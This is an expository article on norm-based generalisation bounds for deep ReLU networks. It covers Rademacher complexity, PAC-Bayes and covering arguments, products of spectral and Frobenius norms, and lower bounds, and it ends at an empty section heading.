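# Norm-based generalisation bounds for neural networks: products of layer norms, path norms and the evidence

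## Generalisation gaps, margins and matrix norms

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which training sets by fitting examples. Modern networks often have far more weights than training examples, yet they mostly do well on new data. Classical statistics would predict that they memorise their examples and do badly on anything new. Norm-based generalisation bounds are one attempt to explain this good performance. They are theorems that limit how much worse a network can do on new data than on its training data, based on the size of the weights instead of their number. A norm measures that size, and the choice of norm matters a good deal.

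Most of the theory concerns feed-forward ReLU networks. An input x, say the pixel values of an image, passes through L layers. Each layer multiplies what it receives by a weight matrix, and every layer but the last then replaces negative entries with zero. That replacement is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), φ(z) = max(0, z). Written out, the network computes

f(x) = W_L φ(W_{L−1} φ(… φ(W_1 x)))

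The width h is the number of units in a hidden layer. The network outputs one score per class and predicts the class with the highest score.

The n training examples are drawn independently from the same source as new data. The training error is the fraction of them that the network gets wrong, and the true error is the probability that it gets a new example wrong. The generalisation gap is the true error minus the training error. Interpolation means training until the network fits every training example, so the training error is zero and the gap equals the true error. A generalisation bound is a proved upper limit on the gap that holds with high probability over the draw of the training set. A bound of 5 is correct but vacuous, because no error rate exceeds 1. For an interpolating network with ten equally common classes, even a bound of 0.9 guarantees nothing better than random guessing.

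### Why counting weights fails

The classical approach bounds the generalisation gap by measuring how many different labellings a class of functions can produce. The standard measure is the VC dimension (after Vapnik and Chervonenkis), the largest number d of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (2017) established that d is of order pL log p for ReLU networks with p weights and L layers, unless they are extremely deep. The gap is then at most about √(d/n), where n is the number of training examples. Even the smaller estimate √(p/n), which Nagarajan (2021) uses to set up the problem in *Explaining generalization in deep learning*, exceeds 1 when there are more weights than training examples.

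*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) showed that tighter constants or a cleverer count would not solve this problem. Zhang and colleagues trained several standard networks twice on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. They trained each network once with the true labels and once with every label replaced by a random one, so that there was nothing to learn. They kept the architecture and training settings the same. The results below are for three networks trained without weight decay (a penalty on large weights) or data augmentation. All three fitted the true labels completely.

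| Network | Weights | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers of 512 | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |

The Inception network has 33 weights per training image, so √(p/n) is about 5.7. A more serious problem is that a VC bound depends only on the architecture and n, and holds for every data source, including one that assigns labels at random. On random labels the Inception network has a gap of 90 points. However tight the proof, any correct bound of this type must therefore be at least 0.90 for this architecture and n, even on the true labels, where the gap is 14 points.

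The effect also appeared on ImageNet, with about 1.28 million images in 1,000 classes, where a larger Inception network fitted 95.20% of random labels although the group had not retuned anything for the task. When they corrupted only some of the CIFAR-10 labels, the networks still fitted the whole training set, and test error rose steadily towards 90% as the share of corrupted labels grew. They also proved that a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d weights can reproduce any labelling of n inputs with d coordinates. For their cropped CIFAR-10 images that is 102,352 weights, a small fraction of the number each network in the table has.

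Explicit regularisation, meaning techniques added to discourage overfitting, does not explain the good results on true labels either. The Inception network reached 89.05% test accuracy with weight decay and random cropping, and 85.75% without them. The difference between a network that generalises and one that does not must therefore lie in the particular weights that training found.

Ten years later, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) still treat the puzzle as unresolved in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*. They are wary of the popular answer that training prefers "simple" networks, such as those with low norm. They object to accounts that stop at the low norm of the one trained network, with no theorem connecting it to performance on new data. Norm-based bounds are an attempt to supply such a theorem by analysing a whole class of functions.

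### Coin flips and uniform convergence

Rademacher complexity measures how flexible such a class is on the n training inputs by how well its functions can match random signs. Let σ_i be a random sign for input x_i, independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. The agreement between a function f and the signs is (1/n) Σ σ_i f(x_i). For each choice of signs, some function in the class agrees best, and the Rademacher complexity is the average of this best agreement over all possible choices.

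With two inputs, a class containing a single function has a Rademacher complexity of 0, because its agreement with the coin flips averages out. A class containing only "always +1" and "always −1" scores 1/2, because its best agreement is 1 when the two flips match and 0 when they differ. A class that can produce all four patterns scores 1, the maximum for outputs of ±1. With 10,000 inputs, the two constant functions score only about 0.008, while a class that can produce every pattern still scores 1. The random-label experiment tests nearly the same thing, and Zhang and colleagues concluded that the class of all networks of a standard size has a complexity close to 1, which makes the resulting bound vacuous.

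For a class of functions with values between 0 and 1, such as an error count, the true average of every function exceeds its training average by at most twice the Rademacher complexity, plus a term for an unlucky draw of the training data. This bound holds with high probability. The last term shrinks like 1/√n and is at most about 0.05 for n = 10,000 and 99% confidence. Sonoda, Mizuno and colleagues (2025) turned the argument into a proof that a computer can check line by line, in *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity*.

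A guarantee that covers every function in a class at once is called uniform convergence, and Nagarajan explains why a weaker guarantee is not enough. If we fix a network before seeing any data, its training error will be close to its true error for all but a few unrepresentative training sets. But those sets can differ from one network to the next, and training picks its network after seeing the data, so it could always pick one for which the training set is unrepresentative. Uniform convergence rules this out because, outside a single small collection of training sets, training error is close to true error for every network in the class.

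Norms come in because the class of all networks is too large for the theorem to give a useful bound. One therefore applies the theorem to a smaller class, such as all networks whose weight norm is below some ceiling, and then checks that the trained network is in that class. Nobody knows the right ceiling in advance, so the proof covers a series of ceilings, each of which loosens the bound slightly. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, still call it unclear whether practical networks fit this scheme.

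A PAC-Bayes bound (PAC means "probably approximately correct") applies to a network with random noise added to its weights. The analyst fixes a probability distribution over weights before training, and the gap is then at most of order √(K/n), where K measures how far the distribution of noisy trained weights is from the fixed one. If both distributions are Gaussian with the same spread σ, K is the squared distance between their centres divided by 2σ². Centring the fixed distribution on the random starting weights therefore makes the bound depend on how far the trained weights are from their initial values.

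### Three norms of one matrix

Take the matrix W with rows (3, 0) and (0, 4). It sends an input (a, b) to (3a, 4b).

The spectral norm of a matrix W is the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. If W maps (a, b) to (3a, 4b), its spectral norm is 4, because the output is never more than 4 times as long as the input, and W stretches (0, 1) by exactly that factor. The spectral norm is also the Lipschitz constant of the map from x to Wx, the most the output can change per unit of change in the input.

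The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squares of the matrix's entries, which here is √(9 + 16) = 5.

*Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks* (Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky, 2017) defines the (2,1) norm of a matrix as the sum of the lengths of its columns, which here is 3 + 4 = 7. The paper applies this norm to the transpose of a weight matrix, so it adds up the lengths of the rows, each of which holds one unit's incoming weights. For this matrix, the rows and columns give the same total.

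On a wide layer, the three norms can differ by much more than 4, 5 and 7 do. The identity matrix of size h, which leaves every input unchanged, has spectral norm 1, Frobenius norm √h and (2,1) norm h. At h = 1,000 these are 1, about 32 and 1,000. A bound for a deep network has to combine such norms across all L layers, usually by multiplying them, so the choice of norm can change the result by many orders of magnitude.

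### The bound for a linear predictor

The simplest case is a linear predictor, which has a single weight vector w instead of layers. It gives an input x the score ⟨w, x⟩, the sum of the products of matching entries. With two classes labelled +1 and −1, it predicts the sign of the score. Let B be the length of the longest input, and consider all linear predictors whose weight vector has length at most ‖w‖.

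For any set of coin flips, such a predictor reaches its best agreement when w points along Σ σ_i x_i, and that agreement is ‖w‖ times the length of (1/n) Σ σ_i x_i. The sum Σ σ_i x_i is a random walk of n steps, each at most B long. Since the flips are independent, the cross terms in its squared length cancel on average, which leaves at most nB². The walk therefore typically ends no more than B√n from its start. Dividing by n gives a Rademacher complexity of at most ‖w‖B/√n. This bound doesn't depend on the number of coordinates, which can be infinite. Sonoda and colleagues include this result in their computer-checked library.

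That bounds the complexity of the scores, whereas the goal is a bound on errors. The margin makes the connection. In general it is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class; for a linear predictor with two classes it is the score times the label. Pick a threshold γ and replace the error count by a softer one, which is 1 for a misclassified example, 0 for an example with margin γ or more, and a straight line in between. The slope of that line is 1/γ, and it multiplies the complexity. The true error is then at most the soft training error plus 2‖w‖B/(γ√n), plus the term for an unlucky draw. If every training example has margin at least γ, the soft training error is zero, and up to constants what remains is

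‖w‖B/(γ√n)

Suppose B = γ = 1 and n = 10,000, so that √n = 100. A weight norm of 10 then gives a bound of 0.1, which is useful for an error rate. A weight norm of 1,000 gives a bound of 10, which is still true but vacuous, since an error rate cannot exceed 1. Reducing the bound for that predictor to 0.1 would take 100 million examples.

The division by γ is needed because rescaling the weights changes both the norm and the margins without changing any prediction. Doubling w doubles every output of the predictor, so the norm goes from 10 to 20 and the margins go from 1 to 2, but the sign of each score stays the same and the ratio is still 10. If a bound used the margin without the norm, scaling up the weights would make the bound as small as one likes. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) makes this point for linear models, and Nagarajan makes it for deep ones. Using the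 norm without the margin fails too. Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2017) point out in *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning* that dividing all the weights by the same number shrinks any norm as far as one wants without changing a single classification.

The same reasoning applies to a ReLU network, where doubling W_L alone doubles every score and every margin. This also matters in practice. Bartlett and colleagues trained AlexNet on CIFAR-10 with true labels and with random labels, and the raw margins of the two networks looked similar. When they divided the margins by a factor based on the weight norms and the inputs, the random-label network had visibly smaller margins, as expected for a harder problem.

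### Small, or moving the right way

A bound can be small enough to certify that a network works, or it can rise and fall with the generalisation gap. Neither property implies the other. Suppose one network has a gap of 0.05 and a bound of 10, and another has a gap of 0.10 and a bound of 20. Both bounds are vacuous, but they rank the networks correctly. A bound of 0.85 for every network trained on ten classes would be non-vacuous but could not rank them.

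A numerically small bound is easy to get if nothing else is required of it. If the finished network is tested on 10,000 fresh examples, its true error lies within about 0.016 of the test error with 99% confidence. Nagarajan points out that this doesn't explain why the network does well on new data, since it only uses the fact that it did. He would rather have a bound that follows changes in the generalisation gap, even if the bound is absurdly large. He also regards getting the effect of training-set size wrong as a more basic flaw than missing small changes due to other training settings. *Generalization bounds for deep learning* (Valle-Pérez and Louis, 2020) similarly separates following trends from giving a small bound. Four of its seven requirements for a good theory concern trends with the difficulty of the data, the size of the training set, the architecture and the training algorithm,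 while being non-vacuous is a separate requirement.

Even for linear models, a smaller norm does not always mean a lower test error. Zhang and colleagues fitted MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, exactly, using the solution of smallest norm, and got a test error of 1.2% with a norm of about 220. Applying a wavelet transform to the images halved the test error but raised the norm to 390. The comparison leaves out B, which the transform also changes, so it doesn't quite refute the linear bound.

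*Bound to Disagree* (2026), summing up earlier work, describes norm-based bounds for deep networks as generally vacuous and sometimes negatively correlated with generalisation. The correlation is not always negative, because norms vary widely in how they behave, as do the ways of combining them across layers.

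## How the product of layer norms enters a generalisation bound

The bound for a linear predictor, ‖w‖B/(γ√n), contains the norm of its weight vector, and most bounds for a network with L weight matrices contain the product of the matrices' norms. The product arises because layer l lengthens a vector by at most a factor of ‖W_l‖, the spectral norm of its weight matrix. The ReLU never lengthens a vector, so an input of length B leaves the last layer with length at most B‖W_1‖‖W_2‖⋯‖W_L‖. The distance between two inputs also grows by at most a factor of ‖W_1‖‖W_2‖⋯‖W_L‖, so this product is an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant.

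Doubling W_1 and halving W_2 changes the sum of the layer norms but not their product or the network's function. *Norm-Based Capacity Control in Neural Networks* (Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro, 2015) shows that any ReLU network can be rescaled, without changing its function, until all its layers have the same norm, and that this balanced version has the smallest sum. Limiting the sum of all squared weights, the quantity that weight decay penalises, therefore limits the product indirectly and weakly. If the squared weights of a 20-layer network sum to 80, every layer can have a Frobenius norm of 2 and the product can reach 2^20, about a million. The same paper proves that when only the sum of squared weights is limited, the number of examples needed to learn grows exponentially with depth.

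Theorists have used three different arguments to derive generalisation bounds that contain a product of layer norms. The resulting bounds differ in the norm used and in their other terms.

### Peeling off one layer at a time

The class consists of all single-output networks whose layers have Frobenius norms of at most M_1, …, M_L, and P_F is the product of these limits. Its Rademacher complexity is the best agreement any network in the class can reach with random signs σ_i, averaged over the signs. Neyshabur and colleagues bounded this complexity by removing layers, starting from the output.

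The last layer takes a weighted sum of the hidden units' outputs, so the argument for linear predictors applies to it. If z_i is the vector of hidden outputs for input x_i, the weight vector that agrees best with the flips σ_i points along Σ σ_i z_i, and its agreement is M_L times the length of (1/n) Σ σ_i z_i.

That length depends on the layer below. Each unit there contributes the square of its agreement with the flips, and this agreement is proportional to the length of the unit's incoming weight vector. If the sum of squared weights is fixed, the total is largest when all the weight is on the one unit that agrees best. The width h therefore no longer matters, and the problem reduces to a single ReLU unit on top of a shallower network.

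The ReLU itself has to go next. It only ever brings values closer together, so it can't add much ability to match coin flips, and a standard result called the contraction lemma makes this precise. Here the lemma costs a factor of 2. The length of a vector ignores sign, so the best unit may agree with the flips or with their exact opposites, and the proof has to pay for both possibilities. Each round therefore removes one layer at the price of 2 times that layer's norm. After L − 1 rounds only a linear predictor is left, and

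Rademacher complexity ≤ 2^(L−1) · P_F · B/√n

Later papers usually quote the factor as 2^L, which is 1,048,576 for 20 layers. The exact factor is 524,288. Because the bound shrinks like 1/√n, offsetting even this smaller factor would take about 275 billion times as many training examples.

The width dropped out only because of the choice of norm. If the limit applied instead to the length of each unit's incoming weights separately, one could replace a unit by h identical copies and let the next layer average them with weights of 1/h. The function would stay the same and each copy's incoming weights would be as long as before, but the averaging unit's incoming weights would have length only 1/√h. Repeating this in further layers makes the product as small as one likes. Neyshabur and colleagues concluded that beyond two layers such a limit guarantees nothing unless something also limits the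 width. Copying does not reduce the product of Frobenius norms, because the h copies raise one layer's norm by a factor of √h and the averaging lowers the next layer's norm by the same factor.

They left open whether the exponential factor is necessary when the product of layer norms is fixed. Their induction could not settle this, because they found a case with three examples in which averaging once and then applying a ReLU raises the complexity.

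Two years later Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir (2017), in *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks*, kept the peeling but carried it out inside an exponential. Let A be n times the Rademacher complexity, and let E denote the average over coin flips. Because the exponential function is convex, every λ > 0 satisfies

A ≤ (1/λ) ln E[ max_f exp(λ Σ σ_i f(x_i)) ]

Each round of peeling still costs a factor of 2, but the factor now lands inside the logarithm:

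A ≤ (1/λ) ln( 2^L · E[ exp(λ P_F ‖Σ σ_i x_i‖) ] )

The logarithm of 2^L is L ln 2, so costs that used to multiply now add. What is left is the random walk Σ σ_i x_i from the linear case, whose average length is at most B√n. Reversing one coin flip changes that length by at most 2B, so the walk rarely ends far from its average, and the exponential adds only a small correction:

A ≤ (L ln 2)/λ + λ P_F² B² n/2 + P_F B√n

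The first term favours a large λ and the second a small one. At the best compromise the two add up to √(2 ln 2 · L) · P_F B√n. Dividing by n gives

Rademacher complexity ≤ (√(2 ln 2 · L) + 1) · P_F · B/√n

The depth factor now grows as √L, which is about 4.5 for 20 layers. With constants included, the factor is about 6.3, and offsetting it would take 39 times as many examples.

Golowich and colleagues argued that even a factor of √L is sometimes too much. A network with one unit per layer is a linear predictor followed by a ReLU, however many layers it has, and its complexity depends only on the product of its weights. They proved a bound for general networks that does not contain L. The Frobenius norm of a matrix is never smaller than its spectral norm, and the two are equal only for a matrix of rank 1, which passes on a single number. If the product of the layers' ratios of Frobenius to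 spectral norm stays bounded over many layers, at least one layer must have a ratio close to 1. Replacing that layer with a rank-1 matrix barely changes the output, and it splits the network into a shallow network that produces one number and a function of that number, which adds little complexity. However, the bound shrinks more slowly with the number of examples n, as 1/n^(1/4) instead of 1/√n, so halving it takes 16 times as many examples instead of four.

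Sellke (2023), in *On Size-Independent Sample Complexity of ReLU Networks*, kept the √n rate and still removed most of the depth factor. The exponential argument allows for fluctuations in proportion to the product of Frobenius norms, but no network's output can exceed B times the product of its spectral norms, which is usually much smaller. Sellke therefore stopped the peeling at several intermediate layers and used the smaller fluctuation each time. Let R_l be the product of ‖W‖/‖W‖_F over the first l layers, with R_0 = 1. Then

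Rademacher complexity ≤ 15 · P_F · (B/√n) · √(R_0 + R_1 + … + R_{L−1})

When every matrix has rank 1, the sum is L and the √L factor returns. When every layer's spectral norm is at most half its Frobenius norm, the sum stays below 2 at any depth. However, the factor in front of P_F B/√n in the newer bound is always at least 15, while the factor in the older bound reaches 15 only at about 141 layers, so the older bound is smaller for a 20-layer network.

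None of this shrinks P_F. Golowich and colleagues point out that a Frobenius norm of 2 in each layer is enough to bring back a factor of 2^L, and they call the assumption of a bounded product "quite restrictive in practice".

### Covering each layer with a finite set

Bartlett and colleagues avoid multiplying Frobenius norms. Their proof replaces the infinite class of networks with a finite list, chosen so that every network is within some distance ε of a member of the list on the training inputs. A list of N functions can match n coin flips, one per training input, only to an extent of order √(ln N/n), so the bound depends on how long the list must be.

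Start with one layer. It receives n vectors, whose overall size is ‖X‖ = √(‖x_1‖² + … + ‖x_n‖²), and multiplies them by W. Let ‖W‖_row be the sum of the lengths of W's rows, the (2,1) norm of the transpose. A result known as Maurey's lemma treats W as a weighted average of very simple matrices, each with a single non-zero entry. Drawing k of these at random, according to their weights, and averaging them gives an approximation whose error is at most ‖W‖_row ‖X‖/√k, however many simple matrices there are. An error of ε therefore needs k = (‖W‖_row ‖X‖/ε)² draws. An h × h matrix has 2h² of these pieces, counting both signs, so there are at most (2h²)^k possible averages, and

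ln N ≤ (‖W‖_row² ‖X‖²/ε²) · ln(2h²)

Width affects the count only through the norm and a logarithm. Using the Frobenius norm instead would give the count an extra factor of the dimension.

For a whole network, the proof builds a list for the first layer, then a list for the second layer applied to each representative of the first, and so on. An error made at layer i grows by at most the product of the spectral norms of the layers above it. The data reaching layer i have grown by at most the product of the spectral norms below it. Write P_S for the product of all L spectral norms, and let layer i use up a share α_i of the total error ε. The logarithm of the full list is then at most

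ln(2h²) · (‖X‖² P_S²/ε²) · Σ_i (‖W_i‖_row/‖W_i‖)²/α_i²

The list is shortest when each layer's share of the error is proportional to (‖W_i‖_row/‖W_i‖)^(2/3). The sum then becomes (Σ_i (‖W_i‖_row/‖W_i‖)^(2/3))³, which explains the unusual exponents in the final theorem.

The theorem allows for reference matrices M_1, …, M_L, which the analyst fixes before seeing the data. For ReLU networks it states that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the training set, every network and every margin γ > 0 satisfy

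true error ≤ (share of training examples with margin at most γ) + Õ( ‖X‖ R_W ln(h)/(γn) + √(ln(1/δ)/n) )

R_W = P_S · ( Σ_i (‖W_i − M_i‖_row/‖W_i‖)^(2/3) )^(3/2)

Here h is the largest dimension of any weight matrix, and Õ hides constants and further logarithms. Since ‖X‖ is at most B√n, the main term is the linear bound with the spectral complexity R_W in place of ‖w‖. Bartlett and colleagues used a close variant of R_W to normalise the margins in their AlexNet experiments.

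Using reference matrices in the proof does not lengthen the list, because subtracting a fixed M_i from every candidate W_i shifts all the outputs by the same amount. Setting them to zero is adequate for a plain network such as AlexNet. For a residual network, in which each layer adds a correction to its own input, the identity matrix is the sensible reference. The spectral norms in P_S are still those of W_i, not W_i − M_i.

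An artificial example shows what each norm does. A ReLU network has 20 layers, 1,000 input coordinates, 1,000 units in each hidden layer and one output, with n = 50,000 and B = γ. Its first 19 weight matrices are the identity and the last is a single row with Euclidean norm 1. The network applies one ReLU to its input and then a linear predictor, so its depth adds nothing. Its product of spectral norms is 1, but its product of Frobenius norms is about 3 × 10^28. With the explicit constants that Bartlett and colleagues give for fixed limits on the norms, the main term of their bound is about 2.2 million if the reference matrices are all zero, and about 26 if the first 19 are the identity instead. The 26 is 72 · ln(2,000) · ln(50,000) / √50,000, which contains only constants, logarithms and the sample size. A multi-layer bound of this type is thus vacuous on a problem of CIFAR-10's size even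 when its norm terms are as small as they can be.

### Adding noise to the weights

*A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks* (Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro, 2017) derives a similar formula from a PAC-Bayes bound. The proof uses the margin to get from the noisy network back to the original one.

Suppose that, with probability at least 1/2, the noise moves no score by more than γ/4 on any input of length up to B. A margin is a difference of two scores, so it moves by at most γ/2. A training example with a margin above γ still has more than γ/2 after the noise, and a new example that the noisy network classifies with a margin above γ/2 is one that the original network gets right. Hence

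true error ≤ (share of training examples with margin at most γ) + 4√((K + ln(6n/δ))/(n − 1))

where K is the distance term of the PAC-Bayes bound. Larger noise makes K smaller, so the best bound comes from the largest noise that keeps the scores within γ/4.

Suppose the noise adds a matrix U_i to W_i. The signal arriving at layer i has length at most B‖W_1‖⋯‖W_{i−1}‖. The noise therefore changes the layer's output by at most ‖U_i‖ times that length, and the layers above can stretch this change by the product of their spectral norms. Adding up the layers gives

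change in output ≤ e · B · P_S · Σ_i ‖U_i‖/‖W_i‖

as long as each ‖U_i‖ is at most ‖W_i‖/L. The factor e, about 2.72, covers the noise in the other layers. It can increase each layer's stretch by a factor of up to 1 + 1/L, and (1 + 1/L)^L is always below e.

Now let every entry of the noise be Gaussian with spread σ. With probability at least 1/2, no layer's noise matrix has a spectral norm above σ√(2h ln(4Lh)). The proof rebalances the layers so that they all have the same spectral norm β, which changes neither the function nor P_S. Setting the change in output to γ/4 and solving for the spread gives

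σ = γ / (42 · L · B · β^(L−1) · √(h ln(4hL)))

If the fixed distribution is centred on zero, K is the sum of all squared weights divided by 2σ². Substituting σ gives the theorem:

true error ≤ (share with margin at most γ) + O( √( (B² L² h ln(Lh) · P_S² · Σ_i ‖W_i‖_F²/‖W_i‖² + ln(Ln/δ)) / (γ²n) ) )

The spread σ depends on β, which is known only after training, but the comparison distribution must be fixed beforehand. The proof therefore uses a grid of guesses at β and takes a union bound over them. This loosens the bound only slightly, because the theorem holds trivially for very small or very large β, and about L · n^(1/(2L)) guesses cover the rest. With 20 layers and 50,000 examples, that is about 26 guesses.

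The PAC-Bayes bound is never better than the covering bound, up to logarithmic factors. The sum of a matrix's row lengths is at most √h times its Frobenius norm, and Bartlett and colleagues use this to derive the PAC-Bayes bound from their covering bound. The first version of their paper used the sum of the absolute values of all entries instead of the row lengths, and either bound could then be smaller, depending on how many weights were close to zero. Neyshabur and colleagues describe the revised covering bound as "strictly better". The PAC-Bayes proof is shorter, though, and easier to modify.

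Neyshabur and colleagues also asked when their bound would beat one that counts weights, assuming the most favourable case, in which BP_S/γ is about 1. The Frobenius norm of a typical layer must then be well below √(h/L) times its spectral norm. With h = 1,000 and L = 20, the ratio of the two norms must be well below 7, and the identity matrix has a ratio of about 32. So the bound beats the weight-counting bound only if each layer stretches a few directions much more than the rest. Neyshabur and colleagues expect no gain for matrices with random entries and no such structure.

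Yi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds*, give several reasons why this argument is loose. It uses the same amount of noise in every direction, although trained networks are far more sensitive to some changes in the weights than to others. It controls the noise through its spectral norm, which can be a loose estimate, and it takes little account of the architecture. They instead choose the shape of the noise in each layer by minimising K, subject to a constraint based on a matrix that describes how sensitive the output is to each weight change. Several earlier bounds are special cases of their framework, and their new bounds for fully connected, residual and convolutional networks are comparable to or tighter than existing ones.

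### The bounds side by side

The table lists the factor that multiplies B/(γ√n) in each bound, omitting constants and, except where stated, logarithms. The peeling bounds apply to networks with one output. Their factor of 1/γ comes from the softened error count, as it does for linear predictors.

| Bound | Norm multiplied across layers | Further norm terms | Depth | Width | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
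| Neyshabur and colleagues, 2015 | Frobenius | none | 2^(L−1) | none | 1/γ |
| Golowich and colleagues | Frobenius | none | √L | none | 1/γ |
| Golowich and colleagues, version without depth | Frobenius | logarithm of P_F over the product of spectral norms | none, but with n^(1/4) in place of √n | none | 1/γ |
| Sellke | Frobenius | ratios of spectral to Frobenius norms | between 1 and √L | none | 1/γ |
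| Bartlett and colleagues | spectral | row sum over spectral norm, per layer | L^(3/2) for similar layers | logarithmic | 1/γ |
| Neyshabur and colleagues, 2017 | spectral | Frobenius over spectral norm, per layer | L^(3/2) for similar layers | √h, times a logarithm | 1/γ |

Which group of bounds is tighter depends on the weight matrices. If every matrix has rank 1, the two products are equal, and the bounds with √L are tighter than those with L^(3/2). If the matrices stretch many directions about equally, as the identity does, the Frobenius product exceeds the spectral one by a factor that grows exponentially with depth, which outweighs any power of L in deep enough networks. The ratio of row sum to spectral norm is never below 1, so, as Golowich and colleagues note, the covering bound is at least of order (B P_S/γ)√(L³/n). Even with B P_S = γ and no constants, this exceeds 1 once L passes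 the cube root of n, which is about 37 layers for 50,000 examples.

Similar powers of depth still appear in newer work. *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026) defines its classes by properties of the functions, and the explicit depth factor in its Rademacher bounds is at most about L in almost all cases, and about √L under a further condition.

### Lower bounds on the class

A looser proof than necessary could explain some of these factors, so it matters which of them are properties of the class itself. Bartlett and colleagues proved that the product of spectral norms is one. Take any linear predictor whose weight vector a has length at most r. A ReLU network can reproduce it exactly with two units per hidden layer:

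- The first layer computes ⟨a, x⟩ and −⟨a, x⟩, and the ReLU keeps whichever is positive.
- The layers in between pass both numbers on unchanged.
- The last layer subtracts the second number from the first, which gives back ⟨a, x⟩, since φ(z) − φ(−z) = z.

The spectral norms are at most √2 · r for the first layer, 1 for the middle layers and √2 for the last, so their product is at most 2r. The class of networks with P_S ≤ 2r therefore contains every linear predictor of length up to r, and its Rademacher complexity is at least as large as theirs. This gives a lower bound of a constant times r‖X‖/n, or a constant times rB/√n if all inputs have length B. The printed theorem omits the 1/n that the paper's definition includes. *Approximation bounds for norm constrained deep neural networks* (2025) uses the same construction, with networks two units wide, to prove a lower bound for ReLU networks.

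Because of the ReLU φ, the bound cannot replace the product of the norms with the norm of the product W_L⋯W_1, which can be far smaller. For example, if W_1 sends a number x to (x, −x) and W_2 adds the two entries, then W_2W_1 is zero, but the network computes φ(x) + φ(−x) = |x|.

The upper bounds with spectral products also contain a second factor, made of row sums or Frobenius norms, which this lower bound leaves out. Golowich and colleagues showed that some such factor is necessary. Suppose that each training input has a single non-zero coordinate, of size B, and that the n inputs are spread evenly over h coordinates. A diagonal first matrix with entries between −1 and 1 has a spectral norm of at most 1, yet it can switch the output on for each coordinate where the coin flips have a positive sum and off for the others. The flips at one coordinate typically have a sum of size about √(n/h),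 so the total over all h coordinates is of order √(hn). Multiplying by B and dividing by n gives a complexity of order B√(h/n), which is √h times more than a linear predictor of norm 1 can achieve. A limit of 1 on the Frobenius norm would force the h entries down to about 1/√h each, and the gain would vanish.

So spectral norms alone cannot give a bound that is independent of the network's size. For more than one layer, however, the construction takes the maximum over the units instead of applying a ReLU to each, so it does not settle the matter for ordinary ReLU networks. The result establishes a factor that depends on width, although Sellke cites it as proof that a dependence on depth is unavoidable.

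For Frobenius norms, the corresponding lower bound on Rademacher complexity is of order P_F · B/√n, which matches the best upper bound at the √n rate except for the factor of √L. The gap is wider for the number of examples needed for classification. In 2015, Neyshabur and colleagues built networks that fit any labelling of n points with margin 1 while their product of norms is only about n, up to a logarithm. Learning such a class therefore takes a number of examples at least roughly proportional to P_F, while the upper bounds scale as P_F².

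All these lower bounds describe the best member of a class, chosen after seeing the coin flips. In the two-unit construction, the signal passes through every layer along the direction that the layer stretches most, so the network reaches its full product of norms, up to a factor of 2. Training need not produce a network like that. W_2 may shrink the direction that W_1 stretches most, and then the product is much larger than the factor by which the network stretches real inputs. A theorem that covers every network with a given product must also cover networks whose layers align as in the construction, so a better bound must use a further property that trained networks have and the worst members of the class lack. Bartlett and colleagues ended their paper by asking whether an average over the data could replace the worst-case Lipschitz constants of the nonlinearities, or whether better lower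 bounds would rule that out.

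## Why multiplying layer norms overstates what a network does

Networks with random weights and trained networks both stretch their inputs far less than the product of their layers' spectral norms allows. The reason is easiest to see in a random network, where one can calculate the numbers by hand.

### A 20-layer network with random weights

He initialisation, a standard starting point for training ReLU networks, draws every weight independently from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 2/h, where h is the layer width. In a network with 20 weight matrices of size 1,000 × 1,000, this variance is 0.002. Each entry of W_1x is then Gaussian with variance 2‖x‖²/h, so the squared length of W_1x is about 2‖x‖². The ReLU sets about half of the entries to zero, which removes about half of the squared length, so the signal enters the second layer about as long as x. After 19 such layers, its length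 is typically still within about 15% of ‖x‖. The last layer has no ReLU, so the output is about √2 times as long as the input.

The spectral norm of a large square matrix of independent Gaussian entries is about 2√h times their standard deviation. With width h = 1,000 and standard deviation √(2/h), each layer has a spectral norm of about 2√2, or 2.83, and the product over 20 layers is about 2^30, or 10^9. Each layer has a Frobenius norm of about √(2h), or 44.7, and the product over 20 layers is about 2,000^10, or 10^33.

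| Quantity for the random network | Value |
|---|---|
| Output length over input length, typical input | 1.4 |
| Largest growth of a tiny change to a typical input | about 15 |
| Product of spectral norms | 1.1 × 10^9 |
| Product of Frobenius norms | 1.0 × 10^33 |

The second row answers an obvious objection. The Lipschitz constant concerns the worst change to an input, so the length of a typical output is too kind a comparison. Close to a typical input, however, the network is a linear map, and random-matrix theory for wide layers puts the spectral norm of that map at about 15. The product of spectral norms is some 70 million times larger. (Some unusual input may lie in a steeper region, so 15 is not the Lipschitz constant itself.)

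The 2^30 is the product of three factors. A layer stretches a typical vector by √2 and its worst vector by 2√2, so assuming the worst direction overstates the stretch by a factor of 2 per layer, or about a million over 20 layers. The product of norms also leaves out the effect of the ReLUs, which cancel the remaining √2 in each of the 19 hidden layers. This adds another factor of about 700. The third factor is the √2 from the last layer.

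Frobenius norms add a further factor of about 10^24, because they count all 1,000 directions of each matrix, although a signal travels along only one at a time. Doubling the width h to 2,000 barely changes the spectral norms or the typical output length, but it multiplies the product of Frobenius norms by 1,024. The bound that Golowich and colleagues proved has no explicit width term, yet its value for this 20-layer random network grows as the tenth power of h.

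### Worst directions that do not line up

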